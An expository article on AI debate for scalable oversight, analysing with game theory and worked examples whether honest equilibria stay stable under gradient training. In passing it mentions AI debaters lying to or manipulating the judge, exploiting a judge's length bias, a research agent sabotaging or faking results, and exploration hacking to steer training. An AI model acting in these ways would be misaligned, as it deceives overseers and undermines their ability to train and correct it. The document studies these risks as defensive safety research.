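# Local Stability of Honest Equilibria in Debate Games Trained by Gradient Learning

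## Debate training and what it means for an equilibrium to be stable

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, the judge names a winner, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely and the loser's less likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. The judge only has to follow an argument in which each side earns its reward by exposing the other's mistakes, and does not need to know the answer.

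In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only one of very many possible lines of argument, so the judge hears nothing about the beaches or the weather. If both sides play well, the line they follow is the one that decides the question.

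Irving and colleagues suggest training by self-play, in which one network plays both Alice and Bob. Because the two share the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers), they are equally strong. A much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a large language model at Google DeepMind this way on mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, votes eight times on whether Alice should win. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

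The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the 2018 authors leave to experiment. If that holds, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium of the game, that some form of gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium, and that "training is stable around the Nash equilibria". They also describe a possible failure in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to counter dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent.

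### Equilibria and gradient play

A debater's strategy is everything it would do across all questions, so for a neural network it amounts to the weights. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In an invented example, each debater can only be honest or lie, an honest debater beats a liar in 80 per cent of debates, and two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. If both are honest, switching to lying would reduce a debater's win rate from 50 to 20 per cent, so honesty on both sides is a Nash equilibrium. If the judge were easier to fool and a liar beat an honest opponent 60 per cent of the time, it would no longer be one. An honest equilibrium of a debate game is a Nash equilibrium in which both debaters give correct answers and expose false ones.

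Nobody can compare a large network with every possible alternative, so much of the theory uses a weaker notion, the local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by making a *small* change of its own. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, set out to identify and compute such points without the convexity that earlier work had assumed (a convex cost has, roughly, a single valley). An invented game shows how a local equilibrium can fail to be global. Alice controls one number x, Bob controls one number y, and each tries to minimize a cost. Alice's cost is 3x⁴ − 16x³ + 18x² − y², and Bob's is the negative of that. Here x = 0 represents honest play and x = 3 represents a fully developed technique of deception. With y at 0, Alice's cost is 0 at x = 0, rises to 5 at x = 1, and falls to −27 at x = 3. Half-learned deception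 is worse for Alice than honesty, but fully developed deception is much better, so the point x = 0, y = 0 is a local Nash equilibrium but not a global one.

Gradient play is the simplest model of how two networks learn against each other. Each player repeatedly moves its own parameters a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost. With step size γ and costs f_A and f_B, Alice replaces x with x − γ·(∂f_A/∂x) while Bob replaces y with y − γ·(∂f_B/∂y). In the game just described, the slope of Alice's cost is 12x(x − 1)(x − 3). If she starts at x = 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the slope is about 3.1, so x moves to about 0.069, and further steps shrink it towards 0. If she starts at x = 1.1, the slope is negative and x moves to 3 instead.

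Unlike the players in that game, debaters change each other's slopes, which makes learning in games different from ordinary optimisation. Suppose Alice chooses x at cost xy and Bob chooses y at cost −xy (another invented game, though similar to standard examples). Neither can gain by moving alone from x = 0, y = 0, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. Under gradient play with γ = 0.1, however, each step multiplies the distance from it by about 1.005, so a small departure doubles in about 140 steps. Alice's slope depends only on Bob's position and Bob's only on Alice's, so the pair circles the equilibrium in a widening spiral, which a lone learner following its gradient cannot do. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) explains that such behaviour can arise because the players' combined motion need not follow the gradient of any single function.

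The debate literature also uses the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, expecting the other, the follower, to see it and play the best reply. In an invented example, Alice chooses between a plain and a bold argument, and Bob between a general rebuttal and a specific check, both without randomizing. The plain argument wins 50 per cent of the time against the rebuttal and 60 per cent against the check; the bold one wins 90 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. If Alice leads, Bob will answer the bold argument with the check, so she does best to choose the plain one, which wins half the time against his best reply, the rebuttal. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because with Bob's rebuttal held fixed, Alice would win more often with the bold argument.

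In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use this notion for a protocol in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover leads because the paper's proof builds a good estimator by playing a given prover repeatedly against itself, which works only once the prover is fixed.

### Four separate questions

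For debate training to produce an honest system, honest play has to be an equilibrium, and training has to find it and stay there after a small push. Training should also bring the debaters back after a large push.

A good deal of theory addresses whether honest play is an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal play before a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, under conditions on the questions and the debaters, that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error that appears in the conditions. The 2018 experiment also bears on this question. Debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that was 59.4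 per cent accurate on random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to commit to its lie in advance. The debaters were search programs, one assigned to be honest and one to lie, and neither learned anything. The result therefore shows that honesty can win, but provides no evidence about training.

A winning strategy may exist without any feasible way to learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for assuming that the debaters already know the judge's rule and largely ignoring how they learn. They model debaters that do not know the rule and get one verdict per question, and they construct cases in which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers while two cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes. They also review two earlier papers that give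 efficient learning rules for debate. These rules guarantee that play *averaged over time* approaches an equilibrium, which is of limited use to a developer who deploys the network as it is at the end of training.

This section asks whether an honest equilibrium is an attracting point, meaning a resting point of learning to which debaters return after every sufficiently small perturbation. Perturbations are unavoidable because the judge's votes are noisy, each batch of questions is a random sample, and the mix of questions changes. Irving and colleagues said they knew of no theory showing why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and based their hope that it would on its record in games such as Go. They also noted that no practical system plays optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave *near* the equilibrium. They hope that near-optimal debaters sometimes miss arguments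 without trying to mislead, but call this "far from a solid argument". Returning to the neighbourhood of an honest equilibrium is of little use if debaters there are not honest.

An equilibrium can recover from every small push and still fail to recover from a large one. In the game with the deceptive technique at x = 3, gradient play undoes a push that leaves x a little below 1 but carries x on toward 3 if the push leaves it a little above 1. Irving and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss a debater that tries to manipulate the judge psychologically or hack the debating software. Safety could come from debaters staying honest throughout training, so that none of them tries this, or from debate working well enough to correct a sudden large defection, with Bob winning by pointing out what Alice is doing. They observe that a system safe only for the first reason probably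 does not withstand large perturbations. Local analysis bears only on the first kind of safety.

Separating these questions helps in interpreting experiments. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer until Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. With a judge like that, brief and honest criticism may never have been an equilibrium, so the result is not necessarily evidence of instability.

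### What a safety argument needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows why the answers matter. A safety case argues, with evidence for each claim, that a system can be trusted not to cause serious harm in its intended setting. This one concerns a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the datacentre. The argument has four main claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; at any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases; the error rate stays within a set bound during deployment; and the setting tolerates that many errors.

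Buhl and colleagues use the word "stability" differently. Their claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct requires assuming that a conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues define for prover-estimator debate. This condition is a property of arguments and is best called argument stability. A game could have argument stability on every question and still have an honest equilibrium that gradient play moves away from.

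The claims about equilibrium and drift depend on the stability of training. As evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues point to diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable. This evidence is weak. A network playing itself in a symmetric zero-sum game wins half the time however well it plays, so a flat reward curve could mean that training has settled or that it is cycling. Rewards are somewhat more informative in prover-estimator debate, where a prover that often answers wrongly has an expected payoff below a known threshold if the estimator it faces is good enough. Neither kind of evidence involves disturbing the trained system and checking whether it returns to its earlier state.

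They must then show that the local equilibrium is approximately a global one, and they admit more weaknesses in this step than in any other. They note that equilibria are quick to compute for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but that debate is not such a game. They are significantly uncertain whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, could reach the global equilibrium in realistic time, and they have no good evidence that it won't settle in a merely local optimum. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them, though they call this judgment "mostly a hunch". The guarantees against exploration hacking that the case requires do not yet exist.

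One check they suggest is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, that is evidence that Alice was not holding back. The check looks directly for a gain by one player alone, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. But it would miss the widening spiral of the xy game, which appears only when both players move.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) included the same gap in the list of open problems it published in May 2025. The team's guarantees concern the equilibria of games, so it needs reason to believe that when training converges, it converges to an equilibrium. The team notes that learning theory guarantees reaching a near-optimum only for convex problems, and training neural networks is not a convex problem.

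Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to counter drift in deployment. Every answer and action goes to debate, and the developer regularly retrains the system on the same reward. They ask for evidence that the developer has set this up properly, with frequent enough updates and a sound way of updating many copies of the model at once. They regard the argument as straightforward where single errors do little harm, and concede that it fails where a few errors could be disastrous. But the argument also depends on the unproved hope from 2018 that training leads to honest play, because training in deployment continues the same learning process. If the honest equilibrium attracts nearby play, each round of updates undoes part of any small departure. If it does not, further updates can enlarge the departure, perhaps into a narrow cycle around honest play or perhaps much further away, and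 retraining more often would not help.

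## Testing an equilibrium with second derivatives

In most cases, the second derivatives of the debaters' costs at an honest equilibrium determine whether gradient learning that starts nearby converges to it. Some of these derivatives measure how a debater's cost curves as its own behaviour changes, and the rest measure how a change in one debater's behaviour alters the gradient that the other follows.

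### Differential Nash equilibria

With Bob held fixed, Alice faces an ordinary minimisation problem, so the usual calculus conditions apply to her. Ratliff and colleagues apply them to every player at once. At any local Nash equilibrium, each player's cost has zero gradient in that player's own parameters and does not curve downward in any direction. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the cost −x⁴ meets both at x = 0, where it has a maximum. They become sufficient if each player's cost curves strictly upward in every direction, which means that the matrix H of second derivatives of the cost in the player's own parameters is positive definite (vᵀHv > 0 for every nonzero v). Ratliff and colleagues call a point that meets these stronger conditions a differential Nash equilibrium, and they prove that it is a strict local Nash equilibrium, so any small change by one player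 alone leaves that player worse off.

Checking the original definition directly requires comparing the equilibrium with every nearby alternative, which the paper treats as generally intractable. The new conditions require only derivatives at a single point.

The invented game with a deceptive technique at x = 3 illustrates the test. The second derivative of Alice's cost is 36x² − 96x + 36, which is 36 at honest play, and Bob's is 2 everywhere, so honest play is a differential Nash equilibrium. At x = 3 Alice's second derivative is 72, so fully developed deception also passes the test, which identifies local equilibria whether or not they are honest.

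### The game Jacobian

A differential Nash equilibrium punishes a player that moves alone, but in training both players move. To follow both, list Alice's derivatives of her cost in her own parameters, then Bob's derivatives of his cost in his. The game Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of this list. If each player has one parameter, x for Alice and y for Bob, then

J = [[∂²f_A/∂x², ∂²f_A/∂x∂y], [∂²f_B/∂y∂x, ∂²f_B/∂y²]],

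with each inner bracket giving one row. The diagonal entries are the players' own curvatures. The off-diagonal entries are the couplings, which measure how much a move by one player tilts the other's cost.

Let d be the players' displacement from the equilibrium. The slopes are zero at the equilibrium, so near it they are approximately J·d, with an error that shrinks like the square of d. Each step of gradient play subtracts γ times the slopes, which turns d into approximately d − γJd. When γ is tiny, this is close to d changing continuously at the rate −Jd, with one unit of time equal to 1/γ steps.

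An eigenvector of J is a nonzero vector v such that Jv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. A displacement along v stays on that line, and its size changes in proportion to e^(−λt), so it shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs α ± βi. Each pair has a plane in which a displacement turns through β radians per unit of time while its size changes roughly as e^(−αt). Any displacement combines such motions. Some matrices have too few eigenvectors, which adds factors that grow like powers of t, but a decaying exponential outweighs them. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, all small displacements shrink to zero, and if any has a negative real part, almost every displacement has a component that grows.

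This reasoning replaced the real costs with an approximation. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, justify the replacement with a standard theorem. Under this theorem, if an equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test, the exact motion converges to it exponentially fast from some region around it. They and some other authors write the matrix with the opposite sign, so that negative real parts mean attraction. Here, players minimise costs and positive real parts mean attraction.

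For noisy updates like those in debate training, Nagarajan and Kolter cite results that learning follows the noiseless motion if the noise has bounded variance and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. They caution that this kind of local analysis does not show that the noisy algorithm will reach the equilibrium.

The test is inconclusive when an eigenvalue of J has a real part of exactly zero. In the xy game, J is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], with eigenvalues ±i. The continuous motion circles the equilibrium forever. The widening spiral in the earlier example came entirely from the finite step size.

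### Why competition does not destabilise

In a two-player zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test, no matter how strong the coupling is. Bob's cost is the negative of Alice's, so his coupling block is the negative transpose of hers. This gives J = [[A, B], [−Bᵀ, C]], where A and C are Alice's and Bob's own-curvature matrices and B is Alice's coupling block.

Let x and y be the displacements of Alice and Bob. Half the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

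−(xᵀAx + xᵀBy − yᵀBᵀx + yᵀCy).

The two middle terms have opposite signs and cancel, leaving −(xᵀAx + yᵀCy). At a differential Nash equilibrium A and C are positive definite, so this rate is negative and the distance always falls. Coupling can rotate the pair around the equilibrium but cannot push it outward. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) give the same argument in terms of eigenvalues in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*. The real part of each eigenvalue of J equals the curvature of J's symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, along the corresponding unit eigenvector, and that symmetric part contains only A and C.

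A small example with invented numbers shows what the motion looks like. Let x₁ be Alice's departure from honest play and x₂ Bob's. Alice's loss is (a/2)x₁² + b·x₁x₂ − (c/2)x₂², Bob's is the negative of that, and J = [[a, b], [−b, c]]. Here a and c measure how sharply the judge punishes Alice and Bob for their own departures, and b is the coupling between the two debaters. Suppose Alice overstates her case when x₁ is positive and understates it when x₁ is negative, while Bob objects too much when x₂ is positive and too little when it is negative. If b is positive, overstating hurts Alice more when Bob objects too much, and objecting helps Bob more when Alice overstates.

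The eigenvalues are (a + c)/2 ± √(((a − c)/2)² − b²). With a = c = 0.1 and b = 1, they are 0.1 ± i. A full turn takes 2π, or about 6.3, units of time, during which a departure shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.63), or about 0.53. Suppose a disturbance pushes Alice to x₁ = 1 and leaves Bob at 0. Her overstatement rewards Bob for objecting, and a quarter of a turn later she is back at 0 while he has reached 0.85. His objections then drive her into understatement, and she reaches −0.73 at the half turn. With little left to object to, Bob becomes too passive and reaches −0.62 three quarters of the way through. Alice can then overstate safely again, and she completes the turn at 0.53. Their combined distance from honest play falls throughout, but Bob starts at honest play and moves away from it during the first quarter of the turn, so a developer who watched only him during that time would think training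 was corrupting him.

### What curvature and coupling each contribute

In this example, departures die out at a rate of 0.1, the average of the two own curvatures. If the judge punishes only Alice, with a = 0.2 and c = 0, the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.995i, so the rate is still 0.1. Bob's departures then die out only because the coupling makes Alice depart too, and the judge punishes her departures.

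Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, separate these contributions for any game between two players with one parameter each, including games that are not zero-sum. Let m be the average of the two own curvatures and h half their difference. Split the two couplings into a shared part p, half their sum, and an opposed part z, half their difference. In the sign convention used here, the eigenvalues are

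m ± √(h² + p² − z²).

The point is attracting exactly when m > 0 and m² + z² > h² + p². Opposed coupling (z) therefore helps stability, while shared coupling (p) and unequal curvature (h) hurt it. In a zero-sum game p = 0, and at a differential Nash equilibrium m > |h|, so both conditions always hold there.

The shared part of the coupling matters in debate because a developer may add rewards that are not zero-sum. For example, a bonus that both debaters earn for moving in the same direction, such as towards the same jargon, adds a coupling with equal entries for Alice and Bob. If their own curvatures are 0.1 and there is no opposed coupling, a shared coupling only slightly above 0.1 makes the honest equilibrium unstable. With an opposed coupling of 1, the shared coupling has to exceed about 1.005, so strong competition between the debaters keeps the equilibrium stable under larger side rewards.

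A companion paper with the same main title, also by Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), covers players with many parameters. In a zero-sum game, any real eigenvalue of J lies between the smallest and the largest own curvature of either player. The real part of any complex eigenvalue lies between the average of the players' smallest curvatures and the average of their largest. If the smallest curvatures are 0.01 for Alice and 0.03 for Bob, every spiral decays at a rate of at least 0.02, whatever the coupling. Chasnov and colleagues also show that a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game still attracts at any ratio of the players' learning rates. The distance argument gives the same result if each player's squared displacement is divided by that player's learning rate.

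The theorem assumes separate parameters for the two roles, but the cancellation also holds for the single network that Irving and colleagues proposed. In self-play, the network's update adds the gradients from the Alice and Bob roles, each computed with the other role held fixed. Differentiating the sum gives the matrix A + C + (B − Bᵀ). The term B − Bᵀ changes sign when transposed, so it contributes nothing to the change in distance, which depends only on A + C. The derivation does not require the two roles to be alike, so it also covers setups like that of Kenton and colleagues, where Alice solves and Bob criticises. The two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, and a constant has no gradient, so the game can be treated as zero-sum. The cancellation also holds if a debater is penalised for the length of its own output or the size of its own weights, because the penalty changes A or C and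 not B.

The theorem suggests a way to improve the fixed-opponent check of Buhl and colleagues. That check misses the spiral in the xy game because each player's loss is flat while the other stays at the equilibrium. A developer could instead push one debater off its strategy and measure how much its loss rises. If the rise grows with the square of the push in every direction, and the same holds for the other debater, then both own curvatures are positive and a zero-sum game has no widening spiral, provided the training steps are small enough. But a large network has far too many directions to test them all.

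### A slightly biased judge

No judge will reward exactly the behaviour the developer wants. Suppose the judge in the two-parameter game slightly favours overstatement by Alice, which lowers her cost by 0.05·x₁ and raises Bob's by the same amount. The equilibrium, where both slopes are zero, moves to x₁ ≈ 0.005 and x₂ ≈ 0.05. J has not changed, so the new equilibrium attracts as strongly as the old one. Most of the shift is in Bob's parameter. He now objects a little more than he should, which cancels most of the benefit Alice would get from overstating. Without the coupling, she would have moved to x₁ = 0.5, about a hundred times as far.

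Such shifts are small if the bias is small enough. Ratliff and colleagues prove that if J is non-singular (none of its eigenvalues is zero) at a differential Nash equilibrium, then after any sufficiently small smooth change in the players' costs, exactly one such equilibrium remains near the original, and it moves smoothly as the costs change. This holds because the conditions for a resting point give as many equations as unknowns, and a non-singular J guarantees that the solution varies smoothly with the equations. Mazumdar and Ratliff prove the corresponding result for changes that keep the game zero-sum, since every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game has a non-singular J. Mazumdar and colleagues infer that, near an equilibrium, gradient play with slightly biased gradient estimates will behave much as it does with unbiased ones.

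These results do not establish how small the judge's bias must be. A bias that adds −0.075·x₁² to Alice's cost lowers her own curvature from 0.1 to −0.05, so honest play is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The bias must be small relative to the curvature, so a judge that barely punishes dishonesty leaves little room for error. In the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's bias toward length let Bob win almost every problem and was probably far too large. Even when the bias is small enough, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium near honest play. In the equilibrium at x₁ ≈ 0.005, Alice still overstates her case a little.

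Where J is singular, an arbitrarily small change to the costs can remove every equilibrium. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms. Betty's cost is u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and Sue's is u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Each does best to match the other, so every point with u₁ = u₂ is a differential Nash equilibrium, and J = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] has an eigenvalue of zero. If we add εu₁ to Betty's cost, for any ε > 0, she wants to stay slightly below Sue while Sue still wants to match her, so no equilibrium remains. This game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, arbitrarily small changes cannot remove a differential Nash equilibrium, but they can remove an equilibrium where a player's cost has no curvature in that player's own variable. Mazumdar and Ratliff show this by taking games of the xy kind and subtracting a small multiple of x² from the cost of the player who controls x.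 That player now gains by moving away from zero in either direction, so the equilibrium disappears.

### What "generic" means

The zero-sum theorem would have little practical use if local Nash equilibria could easily fail to be differential ones. Mazumdar and Ratliff prove that such failures are exceptional. There is an open and dense set of smooth cost functions for which every local Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game is a differential Nash equilibrium, and is therefore attracting. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can turn any exceptional game into an ordinary one, and "open" means that a sufficiently small change to an ordinary game leaves it ordinary. Ratliff and co-authors proved a similar result for games in general in 2014, but it does not settle the zero-sum case, because zero-sum games are such a small subset of all games that every one of them could have been an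 exception.

The proof works by counting equations. With m parameters in total, a resting point must satisfy m equations, one setting each slope to zero. If an own-curvature matrix is singular there, its determinant is zero, which adds at least one more equation. For a typical smooth function, these m + 1 equations in m unknowns have no solution. Since J is the matrix of second derivatives of Alice's cost with the signs of Bob's rows reversed, the two determinants differ at most in sign, and a similar count shows that J is typically non-singular.

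Mazumdar and Ratliff describe the exceptions as a set of measure zero, which would mean that a game drawn at random is almost never one of them. This does not follow from the other games forming an open and dense set. For example, small intervals placed around every fraction between 0 and 1 form an open and dense set even if their lengths add up to no more than 0.01. A random number between 0 and 1 then has at most a 1% chance of landing in that set.

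### Debaters with redundant weights

A more serious problem is that the theorem ranges over all smooth functions of the players' parameters, while the cost of a neural network debater is a special kind of function. It depends on the debater's weights only through the text the judge sees, so it is constant along any path through the weights on which the text stays the same. A tiny change to the cost could remove this flatness, but only by favoring some weights over others that produce the same text, and no change to the judge can do that.

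Such flatness is normal in deep networks. *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) describes earlier work by Cooper, which found that the loss of a deep network typically has curves or surfaces of global minima. Mazumdar and Ratliff start their proof from the fact that a generic smooth function has only isolated resting points, so the general theorem does not cover debaters that are large networks.

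Mazumdar and Ratliff show a case of this with two players of rock-paper-scissors whose move probabilities each depend on three weights. Adding the same number to all three weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the equilibrium, where each move has probability one-third, corresponds to a line of weights. The curvature of each player's payoff in their own weights is also zero in every other direction, because all strategies score the same against an opponent who chooses evenly. In the simulation, the players circled the equilibrium. When Mazumdar and Ratliff changed the payoff by 0.001 times the difference between the players' sums of squared weights, the player they tracked left the equilibrium and ended up always making the same move.

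Redundant weights are less harmful than this suggests. In an invented variant of the debate game, Alice's behaviour depends on the product of two weights, u and v, so that her departure from honest play is uv − 1, and Bob is as before. At u = v = 1, with a = c = 0.1 and b = 1, J has the eigenvalues 0 and about 0.15 ± 1.41i. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising u and lowering v equally, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. If a disturbance moves u to 1.2, learning with small steps brings Alice to u ≈ 1.115 and v ≈ 0.897, where the product is 1 and her play is honest again. The original honest point does not attract on its own, but it lies on a curve of equally honest points that together attract.

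Nagarajan and Kolter prove a result of this kind for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network produces imitation data and a discriminator network tries to tell it from real data. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator matches the real data and the discriminator gives every example the same neutral score. Every generator then does equally well against this discriminator, so the generator's payoff has no curvature in its own parameters, and stability comes from the discriminator's curvature and the coupling between the two networks. They show that the equilibrium is still stable if the remaining zero eigenvalues correspond to directions made up entirely of other equilibria. With a payoff that is linear in the discriminator's output, as in the Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's payoff has no curvature either, and training can cycle without converging.

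Their proof assumes that all equilibria in a small neighbourhood are good ones. The matching assumption for debate is that every direction with a zero eigenvalue leads only to other honest equilibria, which cannot be checked from J. Suppose Alice has another weight w that adds 0, w⁴ or −w⁴ to her cost. At w = 0 the entry in J is zero in all three cases. If the term is 0, w is redundant, and if it is w⁴, w slowly returns to zero. If it is −w⁴, Alice gains by moving w away from zero, and learning does this slowly at first. Growing from 0.1 to 1 takes about 12 units of time, but growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 1,250, so the equilibrium would look stable in a short test with a small push. Curvature can also be zero because a skill is never needed against honest opponents, such as checking for a lie nobody tells. Losing that skill changes how the debater would respond to a dishonest opponent.

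### When some curvature is enough

A direction can lack own curvature and still be coupled to the opponent, like Bob's when c = 0. *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) gives the exact condition for coupling to restore stability. The coupling matrix pairs directions in Alice's parameters with directions in Bob's, and without curvature, gradient play would circle forever in each pair. A local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is attracting exactly when every such pair has some curvature on at least one side. For any fixed own curvature that is not entirely zero, almost every coupling matrix satisfies this condition. In one of the paper's experiments, only one parameter of one player had any curvature and the coupling was random. Gradient play still typically converged, at a rate proportional to that curvature.

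Convergence can also be much faster than it would be if the flattest directions set the rate. When the coupling is much stronger than the curvature and its matched directions are random, Wang and Chizat find that the rate depends on the average curvature, provided the curvature is spread over enough directions. Suppose each debater has 1,000 directions, with a curvature of 0.1 in half of them and zero in the rest. Wang and Chizat's formula gives an expected rate between about 0.04 and 0.05. A single network minimising a loss with the same curvatures would make no progress in the flat directions.

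Two assumptions limit what this implies for debaters. The theorem requires a non-singular J, which excludes redundant weights because they have neither curvature nor coupling. One can set those directions aside and apply the result to the others. The claim about almost every coupling matrix also assumes that coupling is independent of curvature, but in a trained network both depend on the same weights. A weight that hardly affects what Alice writes will have little curvature and little coupling, so coupling may be weakest in the directions where stability depends on it most.

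A developer can also add curvature by penalising large weights. In the example with u and v, adding 0.0005·(u² + v²) to Alice's cost turns the zero eigenvalue into 0.002. The weights now return to a single point, though about 75 times more slowly than the behaviour does. The product uv settles about 0.0001 below its honest value.

Bottman and colleagues show that whether this remedy works depends on the form of the penalty. If every weight has its own coefficient and the network's activation functions are smooth, then for almost any choice of coefficients all resting points of the loss are isolated and non-degenerate. This result excludes networks that use the common ReLU function, which has a corner. Ordinary weight decay, which uses one coefficient for all weights, does not guarantee isolated, non-degenerate resting points for networks with linear activations, and they only conjecture that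 it does for nonlinear ones given enough data. Their simplest counterexample is the function −(x² + y²)²/4. Both this function and the penalty are unchanged by rotation, so a circle of resting points remains.

Their theorem is about one network's loss, but the underlying result holds for any smooth function. That includes the cost in a zero-sum debate with Alice's penalties added and Bob's subtracted, so suitable penalties make J non-singular at every resting point of the debate game. J then has no zero eigenvalues, but it can still have purely imaginary ones, such as ±i in the xy game.

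## Honest equilibria that gradient learning leaves

Gradient learning that starts close enough to any differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game converges to it, but the proof requires one debater's gain to be exactly the other's loss. If the rewards also have a strong enough common part, honest play can meet every second-derivative condition for a Nash equilibrium while learning moves away from it. Neither debater gains by departing from honest play alone, but when one departs, it becomes profitable for the other to depart too.

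### How two departures can feed each other

Take the invented debate again, with x for how far Alice overstates her case and y for how far Bob objects too much. Suppose the developer adds a bonus that both debaters earn when they agree on how much confidence an answer deserves. It pays when Alice is bold and Bob is lenient, and also when she hedges and he is severe. Near honest play such a bonus can add a term s·xy to both costs, which become

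f_A = (a/2)x² + (b + s)xy and f_B = (d/2)y² + (s − b)xy.

Here a and d are the curvatures of Alice's and Bob's costs in their own parameters, b is the opposed coupling from the contest, and s is the common-interest coupling. The game Jacobian is J = [[a, b + s], [s − b, d]]. If Bob stays at y = 0, Alice's cost is (a/2)x², which rises if she moves away from x = 0 in either direction. The same holds for Bob if Alice stays at x = 0. Honest play is therefore a differential Nash equilibrium for every value of s.

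The eigenvalues of J sum to a + d, which is positive, and their product is the determinant, ad − (b + s)(s − b) = ad + b² − s². When s² exceeds ad + b², the product is negative, so the eigenvalues have opposite signs. Honest play is then a saddle of the learning dynamics, and displacements shrink along one line and grow along another. With a = d = b = 1, the threshold is s ≈ 1.41. At s = 1, both eigenvalues are 1 and learning converges to honest play from nearby. At s = 2, they are about 2.73 and −0.73, and a displacement along the unstable line doubles about every 0.95 units of time.

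Departures from honest play grow because the debaters' best replies to each other amplify them. With s = 2, if Alice overstates by 0.1, Bob does best to object 0.1 too little, because the shared bonus is worth more to him than the points he gives up. Alice's best reply is then to overstate by 0.3, so each round of replies triples the departure. In general, each round multiplies the departure by (s² − b²)/(ad), which exceeds 1 exactly when honest play is a saddle.

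Under gradient play, the debaters take small steps instead of jumping to best replies, and their early movement can look like a return to honesty even when they later move away from it. From x = 0.1 and y = 0, Alice's overstatement first shrinks to about 0.084 while the judge punishes it and Bob has barely moved. It is back at 0.1 after about 0.9 units of time and reaches 0.45 after 3 units. By then both debaters have lower costs than at honest play.

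Letting one debater learn faster does not help here, because it multiplies that debater's row of J by a positive number, which leaves the sign of the determinant unchanged. Chasnov and colleagues prove that if each player has one parameter, a Nash equilibrium that attracts at one ratio of learning rates attracts at every ratio. This result does not extend to players with more parameters. In another invented game, Alice has one parameter with curvature 1, Bob has two with curvatures 1 and 3, and J = [[1, 2, 2], [−2, 1, 0], [5, 0, 3]]. The eigenvalues are 5 and ±i. Play spirals toward the equilibrium if Bob learns slightly faster than Alice and away from it if he learns slightly more slowly.

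Mazumdar and colleagues (2018) state that a differential Nash equilibrium with a non-singular J either attracts or is a strict saddle, meaning that some eigenvalues have negative real parts and the rest have positive ones. The three-parameter game is an exception because its J is non-singular but has purely imaginary eigenvalues, though a small change to the game's numbers removes the exception. The rest of their argument holds. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the own curvatures, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and at least one direction always leads back to the equilibrium.

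### Why learning almost never settles at a saddle

The same paper shows that games can have Nash equilibria that do not attract gradient play, and points that attract gradient play but are not Nash equilibria. In potential games, where every player's gradient comes from a single function, every attracting point is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are saddles. The debate game above is a potential game when b = 0.

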